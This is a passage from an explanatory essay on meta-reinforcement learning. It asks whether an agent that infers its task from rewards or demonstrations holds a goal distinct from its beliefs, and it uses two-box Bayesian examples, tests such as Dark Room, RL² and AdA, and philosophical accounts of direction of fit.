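# Inferring a task from experience versus being given a goal: what each shows about an agent's goals

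## Telling an agent its task and letting it find out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Some agents trained this way can do many jobs. A designer can tell such an agent which job to do by giving it a description of what to achieve, or leave it to work the job out from the rewards it receives or from examples of the job done well. Either way, the agent can switch jobs quickly with no change to its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). Whether this switching shows that the agent has a goal inside it, separate from what it knows about the world, depends a good deal on how the agent found out which job to do.

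### A dark room

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a test environment called Dark Room, which is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. It is a 9 × 9 grid in which one square gives a reward, and the agent cannot see which. The *state* is the agent's situation, here its coordinates. An *action* is a step left, right, up or down, or staying put. The *reward function* assigns numbers to states and actions, here 1 when the agent reaches the rewarded square and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode lasts 20 steps, after which the agent goes back to the centre. A *task* is the room with a particular rewarded square, so there are 81 possible tasks.

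Tasks in a family need not differ in their rewards. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that the tasks usually share states and actions but can differ in the reward function, the starting state, or the transitions (what each action does). Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game whose tracks vary in slipperiness. The reward for finishing is the same on every track, so a driver who works out which track this is learns about the road but not about what to aim for. In Dark Room, by contrast, working out the task means finding out where the reward is. The term "task inference" covers both cases, which makes them easy to confuse.

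### Handing over the goal

A goal-conditioned agent has a policy with an extra input, π(a | s, g), where g specifies what to achieve. In a version of Dark Room where the agent is told the goal, g would be the coordinates of the rewarded square. Training varies g from episode to episode and rewards the agent for reaching the square g specifies. After training, a user can change g from one corner to the opposite corner, and the agent walks to the new one.

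In the argument from retasking, we change only the goal g and keep the agent's weights and starting square the same. The agent then takes a short route to the new destination. To do that, it needs to know which way each action moves it and where the room ends. It already used this knowledge to pursue the old goal, so it needs no further training. Whatever sets the destination can therefore change while the knowledge stays the same, which is close to the definition of a goal representation.

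However, an agent could pass this test without any general knowledge of the room that it uses across goals. With 81 squares and 81 possible goals, there are 6,561 combinations, and a table that stored one action for each would pass perfectly. A harder test would withhold some squares as goals during training and name them only afterwards, when the table would have no useful entries for them. Another would put up a wall, retrain the agent on a single goal, and then name a different goal whose route the wall also blocks. An agent that uses the same knowledge for every goal should go round the wall, while one that relies on the table would still walk into it.

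The designer gave the agent a dedicated input for the goal g, so the goal and the situation start out separate. The network may still mix them in its first layer and never separate them again. Retasking is decent evidence of a separable goal when the agent passes the harder tests, but it is only possible if the agent has a goal input to change.

### Leaving the goal out

In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the policy of an agent without a goal input as π(a | s, c), where c is the context, for instance the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far in this task. The notation resembles π(a | s, g), but nobody has written a goal into c, so if the agent heads for the right square, it has worked out where to go from experience.

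Meta-reinforcement learning produces agents of this sort by training on many tasks at once. Beck and colleagues describe it as two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the weights across tasks, and the inner loop is the adaptation within one task. They also treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the state, so the full state is the pair (task, position), but the agent observes only its position, its last action and its last reward. Its score is the total reward over a *trial*, a run of several episodes on the same task, sometimes excluding the first few episodes. Exploring early can therefore raise the score, because the agent can use what it learns in later episodes.

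Two groups developed the recurrent version of this idea in 2016. A recurrent network carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave such a network the current observation, the previous action and reward, and a flag marking the end of an episode. They kept the hidden state between episodes of the same task and reset it when a new task began. They argued that since different tasks call for different strategies, the agent must act "according to its belief over which MDP it is currently in" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal term for this kind of task). In one of their environments, a maze with a randomly placed target, the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in later ones.

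Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on bandit problems, rows of slot machines with unknown payout rates. They compared it with the Gittins index, a calculation that in some versions of the problem gives the Bayes-optimal choice, the one with the highest expected reward given the agent's uncertainty. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, RL² earned 6.7 on average and the Gittins index earned 6.6. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. The same network closed that gap when they trained it to copy the Gittins method's choices, so the weakness lay in the training algorithm and not in what the network could compute.

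Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a similar network on 20,000 episodes of a two-machine bandit, then froze the weights so that only the activations could change. On 300 new episodes, the network still beat two standard algorithms, though not the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else, performance dropped to chance. This shows that the network gets its information about the task from the reward input, but not what form that information takes inside the network.

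Laskin and colleagues produced in-context improvement differently. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved the complete records of its learning, from the first poor attempts to skilled performance. Then they trained a transformer, a network that can use information from across a long sequence, to predict the next action in those records. Each training sequence spans several episodes, so the transformer must predict how behaviour improves between them to be accurate. In a new task it starts with an empty context, fills it with its own actions and rewards, and improves as the context grows.

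The experiment used bandits where the rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time at test. The transformer handled the reversal better than RL² did, and a control trained only on expert records did poorly. The transformer learned to copy algorithms that maximise reward, but its own training loss penalises only wrong predictions of the next action. This makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its training objective.

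Few-shot imitation replaces the agent's own experience with a demonstration. Laskin and colleagues point out that Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that handles many kinds of environment, needs an expert demonstration in its prompt to adapt to a new task. It does not improve by its own trial and error. Moeini and colleagues describe the same limit in related methods, which work best with expert prompts and cannot use the agent's own mediocre attempts instead. A demonstration is also ambiguous. Suppose the context shows an expert walking from the centre of the dark room to the rewarded square. An agent that infers the destination and an agent that copies the moves will behave identically until they start from a different square.

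Language models are the hardest case to interpret. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) prompted models with a task description, all their earlier attempts, and a number labelled "Reward" after each attempt or step. The prompt also included an instruction to explore or to exploit what had worked. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of problems within 50 rounds, compared with 49% for sampling repeatedly and keeping the best answer. The rewards came from GPT-4.1 itself, prompted separately to rate each step. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards, and they concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning in the prompt.

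In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading. They kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but flipped the rewards so that good attempts had low scores, replaced them with random values, or deleted them. The improvement curves barely changed. They then ran a stricter test on coding problems, with six models and the same five attempts under every condition. Performance improved in 147 of the 360 problem–model pairs, and the true rewards did better than both the flipped and the random ones in only 14. Seeing past attempts did have an effect, even without rewards, raising the share of outputs that duplicated one of those attempts from 16.3% to 34.3%.

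I don't think this settles the matter, because the two groups used mostly different tasks and models, and the models Kwon and colleagues tested were fairly small. Song and colleagues also have one result that is hard to explain by copying. They had a model write abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, with the reward as its only guide to the real text, and the overlap between its abstracts and the real ones kept rising over 200 rounds. Still, swapping the rewards while holding the attempts fixed is the more direct test, since a model may improve with rewards in its prompt even if the rewards themselves contribute little.

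### Most systems do both

GPT-4.1 received its goal of making 24 in the task description, so it only had to find an answer. That puts it somewhere between a goal-conditioned agent and one that starts with only its own experience. Many capable systems are in the same position.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, shows the mixture most clearly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes training it in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task's goal is a condition on the state of the world that is either true or false, and the agent receives reward only while it is true. AdA receives an encoding of that goal as an input, but it may not be told the world's *production rules* in full. Under these rules, when a certain condition holds, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, those objects disappear and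 others appear in their place. The designers can show a rule in full, hide one of the objects in it, hide the relation the objects must stand in, or reveal only that some rule exists.

AdA's memory persists across repeated trials of the same task while its weights stay fixed. Its score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks not seen in training, and on 30 hand-written tasks it improved about as fast as human players. On a task where combining the wrong pair of objects destroys them, it tried combinations in early trials until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently. When an expert demonstrated a task by controlling AdA's body in the first trial, AdA did better in the remaining trials than it did unaided, though not as well as the expert.

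AdA is a landmark of adaptation without retraining, but it is weak evidence that agents infer *goals*, because it had its goal from the start and the goal stayed the same from trial to trial. It improved by learning about hidden rules and executing better, which makes it closer to the slippery racetrack than to the dark room. There is also no ready-made account of what happens inside it. Hoppmann and Scholz describe AdA as a transformer version of VariBAD, a method that explicitly models uncertainty about the task. Bauer and colleagues describe a "black-box" agent, in which any such estimate would have to form inside the general-purpose memory.

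The weights stay fixed in every row of the table below.

| Agent | What it is told | What it must find out | What changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned agent in a grid | The goal square | Nothing about the goal | Its position and, if the user chooses, the goal input |
| Recurrent network in a maze | Nothing about this maze | Layout and target | Hidden state |
| Transformer trained on learning histories, in Dark Room | Nothing about the goal | The paying square | Record of its own experience |
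| Agent prompted with a demonstration | An expert's actions | What the expert was after, or only what to do next | Contents of the context |
| GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24 | The task, in words | A solution | Past attempts and scores in the prompt |
| Adaptive Agent | The goal and any visible rules | Hidden rules | Memory of earlier trials |

### Does finding out count for more, or for less?

When an agent has a goal input, an experimenter knows exactly what to change. An agent that finds the rewarded square on its own has no such input, and whatever determines its current destination is mixed in with its record of where it has been and how much time has passed. But if the two do turn out to be separable, the agent developed that separation without the designer building it in. So does adaptation without a goal input strengthen or weaken the claim that an agent has a distinct goal representation?

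One answer is that inferring a task strengthens the claim that the agent has a goal, because the inferred task directs behaviour just as a goal input would and so is the agent's goal. A second is that the inferred task is only a belief about where reward lies, and the agent's goal in every task is to get reward. A third is that fast adaptation shows that the agent's policy depends on history, but is not by itself evidence of a separate goal.

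## How a task belief is formed and how it differs from a goal

The three answers differ on what an agent has once it has worked out its task. We can describe this exactly for an ideal agent, which has a probability for every task it might be in and revises those probabilities after each step.

In a small example, an agent has two boxes, left and right. On each turn it opens one of them and finds either a reward of 1 or nothing. There are two possible tasks, equally likely at the start. In the Left task, the left box contains a reward with probability 0.8 and the right box with probability 0.2. In the Right task, the probabilities are reversed. The task stays the same throughout, and nobody tells the agent which one it is.

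### The task as a hidden part of the state

In the standard model, as described in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019), the full state is a pair (s, w), where s is the situation the agent sees and w is the hidden task. The task is drawn from a prior p(w) before the first step and then stays fixed. In the example, w is Left or Right, with prior probability one half each, and s hardly matters because the room always looks the same.

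Let h be the history of states, actions and rewards so far. The task belief, b(w), is the probability of each task given that history, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(w | h) ∝ p(w) · p(s₀ | w) · ∏ P(s′ | s, a, w) · R(r | s, a, s′, w)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is calculated for every task and divided by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The first two terms are the prior and the probability of the starting state s₀. The product ∏ runs over all the steps so far. For each step, P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ if the task is w, and R is the probability of the reward r that followed. Tasks that made the actual events likely therefore gain probability over tasks that made them unlikely.

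With only two tasks, odds are easier to follow than probabilities. A reward from the left box has probability 0.8 in the Left task and 0.2 in the Right task, so it multiplies the odds of Left by 4. An empty left box divides them by 4. Two rewards from the left box take the agent from even odds to 16 to 1 for Left, a probability of about 0.94. If the left box is then empty three times, the odds fall to 4 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 4. The agent now assigns Right four times the probability of Left, so it switches boxes.

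The agent's own choices don't appear in this formula. It chose the left box without knowing w, so the choice was equally probable in both tasks and cancels out. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain this in causal terms, saying that the agent should treat its actions as interventions and only its observations as evidence. An agent that treated its actions as evidence could become more confident in Left each time it opened the left box, whatever it found inside. A demonstrator's choices can be evidence, however, because the demonstrator may know the task. If an expert picks the better box 90% of the time, seeing her open the left box once gives odds of 9 to 1 for Left, even if the observer never sees what was in it.

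### Why the agent can forget the rest

Humplik and colleagues show that an optimal agent does not need the whole history, provided it keeps s and b. For any action, the probability of each next state and the expected reward are averages over the tasks, weighted by b, so the history affects them only through the belief. The next belief also depends only on the present one and on what has just happened:

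b′(w) ∝ b(w) · P(s′ | s, a, w) · R(r | s, a, s′, w)

Two histories that end in the same situation with the same belief therefore offer the same prospects under any plan, and the same action is best after both. After two rewards and two failures from the left box, the agent is back at even odds and should act as if it had no experience at all. (If the number of turns is limited, the number remaining counts as part of s.)

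This result concerns the information an optimal policy needs, so an agent can behave optimally without storing a list of probabilities. In the two-box game, it could store one whole number, adding 1 for every result that favours Left and subtracting 1 for every result that favours Right. If the tally is n, the odds are 4ⁿ to 1, but the agent never has to calculate them. It can open the left box whenever the tally is above zero.

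Ortega and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small recurrent network to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The network only needs to track the number of heads and the number of tails, so heads-then-tails should leave it in the same state as tails-then-heads. When they plotted the network's memory states, the plot closely resembled the grid of counts that theory predicts. They also warn that training doesn't force a network to discard distinctions that make no difference to its predictions, and that two training runs with different starting weights can organise their memories differently. So it makes sense to count any internal state that functions as a task belief as one, whatever form it takes.

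An agent needs to remember more than its task belief if parts of the situation stay hidden even from someone who knows the task. Computing the exact belief is impractical for all but the simplest problems, so Humplik and colleagues trained a separate network to approximate it.

### An instruction is also an observation

Suppose that before the first turn, a source tells the agent "left". In the hidden-task model this message is one more observation, and the agent should weigh it by how reliable the source is. If the source is right 95% of the time, the message has probability 0.95 in the Left task and 0.05 in the Right task, which gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of Left. Two empty left boxes reduce the odds to 19 to 16, which still slightly favours Left. A third makes them 19 to 64, and the agent switches. If the source were right 99.99% of the time, the agent would switch after seven empty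 left boxes.

Suppose the agent trusts the source completely. The message has probability 0 in the Right task, so the agent's belief in Right becomes 0. Every later update multiplies that 0 by another number, so the belief stays at 0. The agent will keep opening the left box even if it finds the box empty a thousand times in a row.

A goal input that the agent fully trusts is an observation that puts all the probability on one task, so a goal-conditioned agent is a limiting case of an agent that infers its task. Beck and colleagues also connect the two, describing task inference as an attempt to turn the problem of an unknown task into the easier problem of acting on a known one.

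Some cases fall between inferring a task and being given one. In one of Humplik and colleagues' environments, a rolling robot has to visit tiles on a 3 × 3 pad in a secret order, one of 704 possible sequences. During training they showed the agent a random selection of the sequence's entries, sometimes all of them and sometimes none. Each visible entry rules out the sequences that do not fit it, and the agent has to find the rest by trial and error. It is hard to say how many entries the agent must see before it is being instructed rather than inferring the task.

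Persistence is therefore a poor sign of a goal. In this example, one agent gives up on the left box after three failures and another never gives up, but both are trying to get rewards. They differ only in how far they trust a source, so never giving up doesn't show that the left box is an agent's goal. Experience can also make an agent persist. After 20 rewards from the left box, it would take 21 failures to make the agent switch.

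### Why uncertainty leads to exploration

In the current two-box game, the agent never has to choose between learning about the task and seeking a reward. Finding the right box empty favours Left by 4 to 1, just as finding a reward in the left box does. Both boxes are therefore equally informative, and the agent can open whichever seems more likely to hold a reward. Exploration becomes a separate activity only when an action is more useful for the information it provides than for its reward.

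Suppose a sign on the wall shows the task and the agent has one choice of box left. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the likelier task. Without the sign, it opens the box that is better in that task and expects to earn 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. With the sign, it is sure to open the better box and expects to earn 0.8. The value of the sign is the difference, 0.6(1 − p), which is 0.6 times the probability that the agent is wrong about the task, so the sign is worth nothing to an agent that is certain. It is worth 0.30 at even odds, 0.12 at a belief of 0.8, and about 0.035 at 0.94, the agent's belief after two rewards.

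The sign is more useful when more turns are left, because the agent can use the answer on each of them. If reading the sign takes up a turn and the agent starts at even odds, it should ignore the sign in games shorter than 12 turns and learn by opening boxes. At 12 turns, reading the sign and then opening the better box 11 times earns slightly more on average (8.800) than opening boxes on every turn (8.795).

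So an agent can explore without having a separate drive to do so. It gives up a turn to read the sign because it is trying to earn as much as possible over the whole game and does not know which task it is in. If it knew the task, it would earn less by reading the sign. Beck and colleagues give an example in which the goal lies somewhere on a circle around the agent's starting point. An agent that knows the location goes straight there, while one that does not spends most of its time searching around the circle.

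Beck and colleagues explain why giving the informed agent a best guess as its goal input doesn't always turn it into the searching agent. The initial guess may be the centre of the circle, even though believing the goal could be anywhere around the circle is very different from believing it is in the middle. No goal ever lies at the centre, so the informed agent has never trained on that input and its behaviour is unpredictable.

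An agent can also act on a belief by picking one task at random, according to its probability, and behaving as if it were the true one. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. With a belief of 0.8, a Thompson sampler opens the better-looking box 80% of the time and expects to earn 0.608 per turn, while always opening that box would earn 0.68. It also never reads the sign, because it acts like an agent that already knows the task and so doesn't need the sign. Humplik and colleagues saw the same weakness when the target lay on a semicircle. An agent that sampled tried only one target in each episode, while theirs searched as much of the arc as it could without revisiting any of it.

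Ortega and colleagues note that a sampler that picks a new task at every step can behave erratically, and that one remedy is to pick less often, for instance once per episode. A sampler that keeps one pick for a whole episode heads for a single destination throughout, even though its belief is still spread over many tasks. In such an agent, the picked task is a better candidate for a goal representation than the belief is. The picked task can change from Left to Right without any change in what the agent knows.

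### When there is nothing left to learn

Exploration stops being worthwhile on the last turn, or when no available action could change the belief. From then on, the belief matters only as a set of weights, and the agent acts on the *average reward function*:

r̄(s, a) = Σ b(w) · r(s, a, w)

Here r(s, a, w) is the expected reward for action a in situation s if the task is w, and the sum Σ runs over all tasks. On the last turn, the odds are 16 to 1 for Left, so the average reward is about 0.76 for the left box and 0.24 for the right.

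The action with the highest average reward across the possible tasks may not be the best action in any of them. Suppose there is also a middle box that gives a reward with probability 0.6 in both tasks. If the tasks are equally likely on the last turn, the left and right boxes are each worth 0.5, so the agent opens the middle one. An agent that knew the task would not open the middle box in either case. The middle box remains the best choice until the probability of one task passes two thirds.

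With three turns to go, the agent should start with one of the other boxes, because the middle box reveals nothing about the task. Opening the left box first and then choosing based on its contents earns 1.89 on average, compared with 1.80 for opening the middle box three times.

It is hard to say which task an agent is pursuing when it opens the middle box. Opening that box is rational and directed at reward, but neither task calls for it. Anyone who identifies an agent's goal with the task it has inferred needs to account for cases like this, where the agent has not settled on a task.

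### Evidence and success

An ideal agent's belief and goal are easy to tell apart because the belief changes with every result, while the objective of earning as much reward as possible stays the same in every task. They are harder to tell apart in a trained network, whose parts are not labelled. If a network plays the two-box game by keeping a tally, the tally records the evidence for Left and also leads the agent to choose the left box, so it looks like both a belief and a goal.

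Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief is wrong and should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world. A surveyor's drawing of a house is like a belief, and an architect's plan for the house is like a desire. If the house has a window that is missing from the drawing, the surveyor should correct the drawing, but if the window is missing from the plan, the builder has made a mistake.

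Goals have the same direction of fit as desires, in that an agent tries to make the world match them. The belief "This is the Left task" can be false, and finding three empty boxes is a good reason to doubt it. Those boxes are also a bad result when judged by the goal "Earn as much reward as possible", which cannot be false.

This suggests a two-part test. The experimenter first changes only the evidence, for example by arranging for the left box to be empty. If the agent's internal state is a belief, its odds should change by a factor of 4 with each result, whatever the order of the results. The experimenter then changes only the stakes, by announcing that each reward will now subtract a point from the agent's score. An agent with odds of 16 to 1 for Left should switch to the right box at once, while still expecting the left box to give rewards more often. An internal state is working as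 a belief if it changes with the evidence but not with the stakes.

Both parts can mislead. A belief held with complete certainty will not change with the evidence, as the agent that fully trusts its source shows. Some goals do change with the evidence, because they are means to something else. For example, the agent drops the subgoal of opening the left box when the right box starts to look better. A state that responds to evidence could therefore be a belief or a subgoal derived from one. An agent that has only trained with rewards worth having may also be unable to use the announcement about the stakes, so if it carries on as before, that may only reflect a gap in its training.

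### Being unsure

An agent can divide its belief between tasks that rule each other out, so raising the probability of Left lowers the probability of Right by the same amount. One way to test for this is to offer the agent a look at a sign that is only worth seeing if it is unsure of the task. With one choice left, the agent should be willing to give up 0.2 in reward to see the sign at even odds, but not at a belief of 0.8, when the sign is worth only 0.12. If the amount it will give up depends on its uncertainty in this way, the agent is treating the task as something it could be wrong about.

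Choosing the middle box is much weaker evidence that the agent is uncertain about its situation. The average reward function is a weighted sum, and the choice doesn't show whether the weights are probabilities. An agent that was certain of its situation but cared equally about two different things could compute the same sum and open the same box, although it would have no use for the sign, which helps only an uncertain agent.

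A Thompson sampler fails the sign test even though it is uncertain, so failing does not show that an agent is sure of its task. An agent might also pass out of habit, if its training rewarded it for reading signs. Varying the odds together with what the agent must give up to read the sign makes this less likely, since a simple habit would not follow the value of the information so closely.

### Combining with new knowledge

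In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) identify two properties of goals. Goals control rational behaviour, meaning that they steer an agent towards actions likely to achieve them and can override its habits. They are also *compositional*, so they combine with other goals and with new knowledge to change behaviour systematically. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will still train, but will increase the distance gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Abel and Ho think these two properties motivate most formal accounts of goals, but do not offer them as a strict definition.

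Goals combine differently from the tasks in a belief. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and sometimes the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the two goals before planning, it collects all three. An agent that is unsure whether it is in the Left or the Right task has no such combined aim, because it thinks only one of them is the real task.

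The classic test of whether behaviour combines a goal with new knowledge comes from animal psychology. In the version Abel and Ho describe, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old location after very little further training, this counts as evidence that it has a goal representation. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit.

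A similar test for the two-box game would be to reliably inform the agent that someone has swapped the contents of the boxes. An agent that seeks reward and was confident of Left should switch to the right box before seeing any failures. An agent whose goal is to open the left box should keep opening it.

The agent that changes boxes has combined the news with something it already had. It still pursues reward, but it has changed its view of which box gives the most reward. Passing this test is therefore evidence that the agent has some goal, but little evidence that the inferred task is that goal.

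Failing it is not conclusive either. In the hidden-task model w never changes, so an agent that has only met fixed tasks may not be able to use the news, and will then look as though it wants the left box for its own sake. Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour, as in Abel and Ho's example of "eat out less" and "cook at home more". In the two-box game, rewards of 7 and 2 would produce the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0.

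The table below compares five agents that initially open the left box (the Thompson sampler does so 94% of the time). Each column represents a separate change, and each agent has one choice left when someone offers it the sign.

| Agent | The left box is empty three times | Someone sells a look at the sign | Reliable news that the contents were swapped | A wall blocks the usual path, with a way round |
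|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward, 16 to 1 for Left | Opens right | Pays up to 0.035 | Opens right | Goes round |
| Seeks reward, fully trusts the message "left" | Opens left | Pays nothing | Opens right | Goes round |
| Seeks reward by Thompson sampling, 16 to 1 for Left | Opens right 80% of the time | Pays nothing | Opens right 94% of the time | Goes round |
| Aims to open the left box | Opens left | Pays nothing | Opens left | Goes round |
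| Has a habit of walking left | Opens left | Pays nothing | Opens left | Stops at the wall |

Three of the five agents keep opening the left box after it fails, but opening it is the ultimate goal of only one of them. No single test separates all five agents, although the four tests together do. Real agents are harder to tell apart, because the experimenter does not start with a list of five candidates, and there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot always reveal which combination of beliefs and goals produced it.

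### Can the two be separated at all?

These tests assume that an agent's picture of the world and its standard of success are separate things. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes instead that the two emerge together from the agent's goal. It draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects under one concept because the objects serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink of water groups various objects together as cups. A person walking to the park can treat every route as equivalent until she wants a coffee on the way. The routes that pass her favourite café then become a separate category.

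This argument applies to task beliefs. The Left and Right tasks differ only in where the rewards are, so an agent that did not care about reward would have no reason to distinguish them. Beck and colleagues make the related point that an agent in training needs to identify only the task differences that affect what it should do. For example, a well-trained agent can leave the position of an irrelevant object out of its task belief, even if the task description includes it. The content of a task belief therefore depends partly on the agent's purpose.

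However, this does not mean the goal determines what the agent believes. Reward may be the reason an agent distinguishes Left from Right, but once it does, an empty left box is evidence for Right whatever the agent wants. Amir and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the agent's model of its environment is fixed, and set aside how the agent acquires or updates it. Task inference is a form of this updating, so their theory as it stands explains little about it. Their argument poses a bigger problem for anyone trying to find a belief and a goal inside a trained network. If the network only ever used its task belief to get reward, training did not particularly favor storing the two separately.

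## The view that the inferred task is the agent's goal

A goal input matters because the rest of the agent uses it to choose actions. On the first of the three views, the same parts of the agent use an inferred task in the same way, so if the goal input counts as a goal, the inferred task should too. The hidden-task model also supports this view because it treats an instruction as just evidence that the agent trusts. Anyone who calls an instructed destination a goal but a discovered one only a belief needs a reason other than where the information came from.

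Parts of this argument are in print, but the step from representing a task to having it as a goal is a reconstruction. Beck and colleagues say that one policy can sometimes serve both known and inferred tasks. In *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, Lee Sharkey argues that agents that learn to adapt must represent the variables that define their task. Beck and colleagues come close to the reconstructed step when they describe a distribution over tasks as the agent's "belief about what it should do".

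### One policy, two ways of supplying the task

Once an agent knows its task for certain, it has nothing left to learn. Beck and colleagues point out that it could then plan a solution from scratch or use a policy trained with the true task as an input. Adapting to a new task therefore has two parts, identifying the task and acting on it, and a goal-conditioned agent already does the second.

Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, built an agent in which two encoders feed one policy head, the part of the network that chooses actions. One encoder turns the designer's description of the task into a short vector, and the other, a recurrent network, turns the agent's history into a vector of the same size. Training rewards the agent for acting well on either vector and penalises the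 squared distance between them. At test time the designers withhold the description, and the policy head chooses actions from the history vector alone.

They tested this on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The physics had a 10% chance of changing at every step. Their agent scored 97.2 out of 100, compared with 76.0 for a plain recurrent network. Without the distance penalty, it scored 79.0. Three runs per method is weak evidence, but it suggests that sharing a policy head does little by itself to make an inferred task work like a given one, and that the designers needed the penalty to bring the two together.

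CartPole also shows a weakness in the argument. Its tasks differ in properties such as the cart's weight and the pole's length, but the aim is always to keep the pole up. The vector that replaces the description at test time therefore contains information about the world but not about what to aim for, so it can fill the same place as an instruction without being a goal.

The same group's maze is a fairer test because its hidden variable is which of two locations gives a reward of 1 and which gives −1. A sign shows which is which. An agent that knows the answer goes straight to the right location. If the sign is behind the starting point, an agent that doesn't know should begin by walking away from both locations, which no instruction about the goal would make it do. A shared policy can learn this only if it also trains on vectors from agents that are still unsure. Beck and colleagues recommend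 the same training for the agent that searches around a circle.

A defender of the view could say that the inferred task becomes the agent's goal only when the agent is nearly certain of it. That fits what should happen after the agent reads the sign. But it doesn't explain why the agent walks to the sign, unless the agent also has a standing aim, such as earning reward, that gives it a reason to read the sign.

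Some newer agents make a better case. Behavioural foundation models learn from records of an environment that contain no rewards. As *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such a model learns a list of features φ(s) for each state s, and a policy for every vector z. The vector stands for a reward function:

r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz

This multiplies each feature by its weight in z and adds the results. Given some states and their rewards, linear regression finds the weights, and the policy for that z is ready to use.

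The vector z can also come from other sources. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a model called HILP, whose user can set z to the direction from the current state to a goal state or fit it to reward samples. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) reports that z can come from an expert demonstration in a related family of models. Instructions, rewards and demonstrations therefore all become values of one variable. Like changing a goal input, changing z does not affect the model's knowledge of its environment.

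However, z can only express what the features capture. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) warns that fitting a reward function to those features may remove crucial parts of the task. If the features for the dark room recorded only the agent's row, the regression would give every square in the rewarded row the same value, and the agent might settle on the wrong one. It would then have a goal, but not the one its user meant. These policies also act as if z were correct, so they give the agent no reason to visit a sign.

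### Does adapting require representing the task?

The designers of all these agents built in a place for the task. Sharkey gives a reason to expect something similar in agents without that design. He lists four conditions for learning to adapt: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory that lasts, and training on a range of tasks. An agent that meets these conditions can judge whether its actions brought it closer to something valuable. To do so, he says, it "must represent the key task variables", since a state that is valuable in one task may be worthless in another.

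He thinks most reinforcement learning meets the conditions by default. Even a single maze becomes a range of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, and an agent with no internal memory can sometimes use its surroundings as memory. But the broader the notion of a task, the less it has to do with goals. If a new starting square makes a new task, an agent can represent its task just by knowing where it is.

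The word "must" is also too strong if it means that the agent represents the task separately from its next action. Suppose an agent in the two-box game returns to a box after a reward, switches after a failure, and remembers only which box to open next. From its second turn onwards, it picks the better box 80% of the time and earns 0.68 per turn, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its memory carries information about the task, but "open left" describes that memory at least as well as "this is the Left task".

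Sharkey goes further and argues that such agents will probably learn to plan. He takes a formula from Ortega and colleagues, where a is the action, h the history and ψ the variables that define the task:

P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) · P(ψ | h) dψ

The first factor is the probability that a is the best action if the task is ψ, and the second is the task belief. The integral averages the first factor over all possible tasks, weighted by the second. An agent can't consider every task, so Sharkey suggests it might sample a few likely ones, work out the best action in each by predicting consequences, and choose the action that works best across the sample. He thinks these steps resemble planning. They would also support the first view, although he does not use them for that, because an agent that could work out what to do in whichever task it was considering would have a goal-conditioned policy inside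 it.

The formula does not quite support this. Ortega and colleagues derive it for agents that learn to predict the actions of experts who know the task, and it describes Thompson sampling. For instance, an expert who knows the task never opens the middle box, so the formula gives that action a probability of zero, even on the last turn when the tasks are equally likely and the middle box is the best choice. Ortega and colleagues separately treat agents like RL², which learn from reward. For these agents, the best action is the one with the highest expected total future reward.

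Sharkey's point about planning may still hold after the correction, since that total also averages over tasks and depends on what the agent will do later. But in the training method Ortega and colleagues describe, the network learns to estimate the total directly from its memory. Training does the hard calculation in advance, so the agent need not compare possible tasks when it acts. Sharkey himself says that agents might learn shortcuts that approximate the whole integral at once, and he calls his evidence for planning weak.

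### A network for the belief and a network for the action

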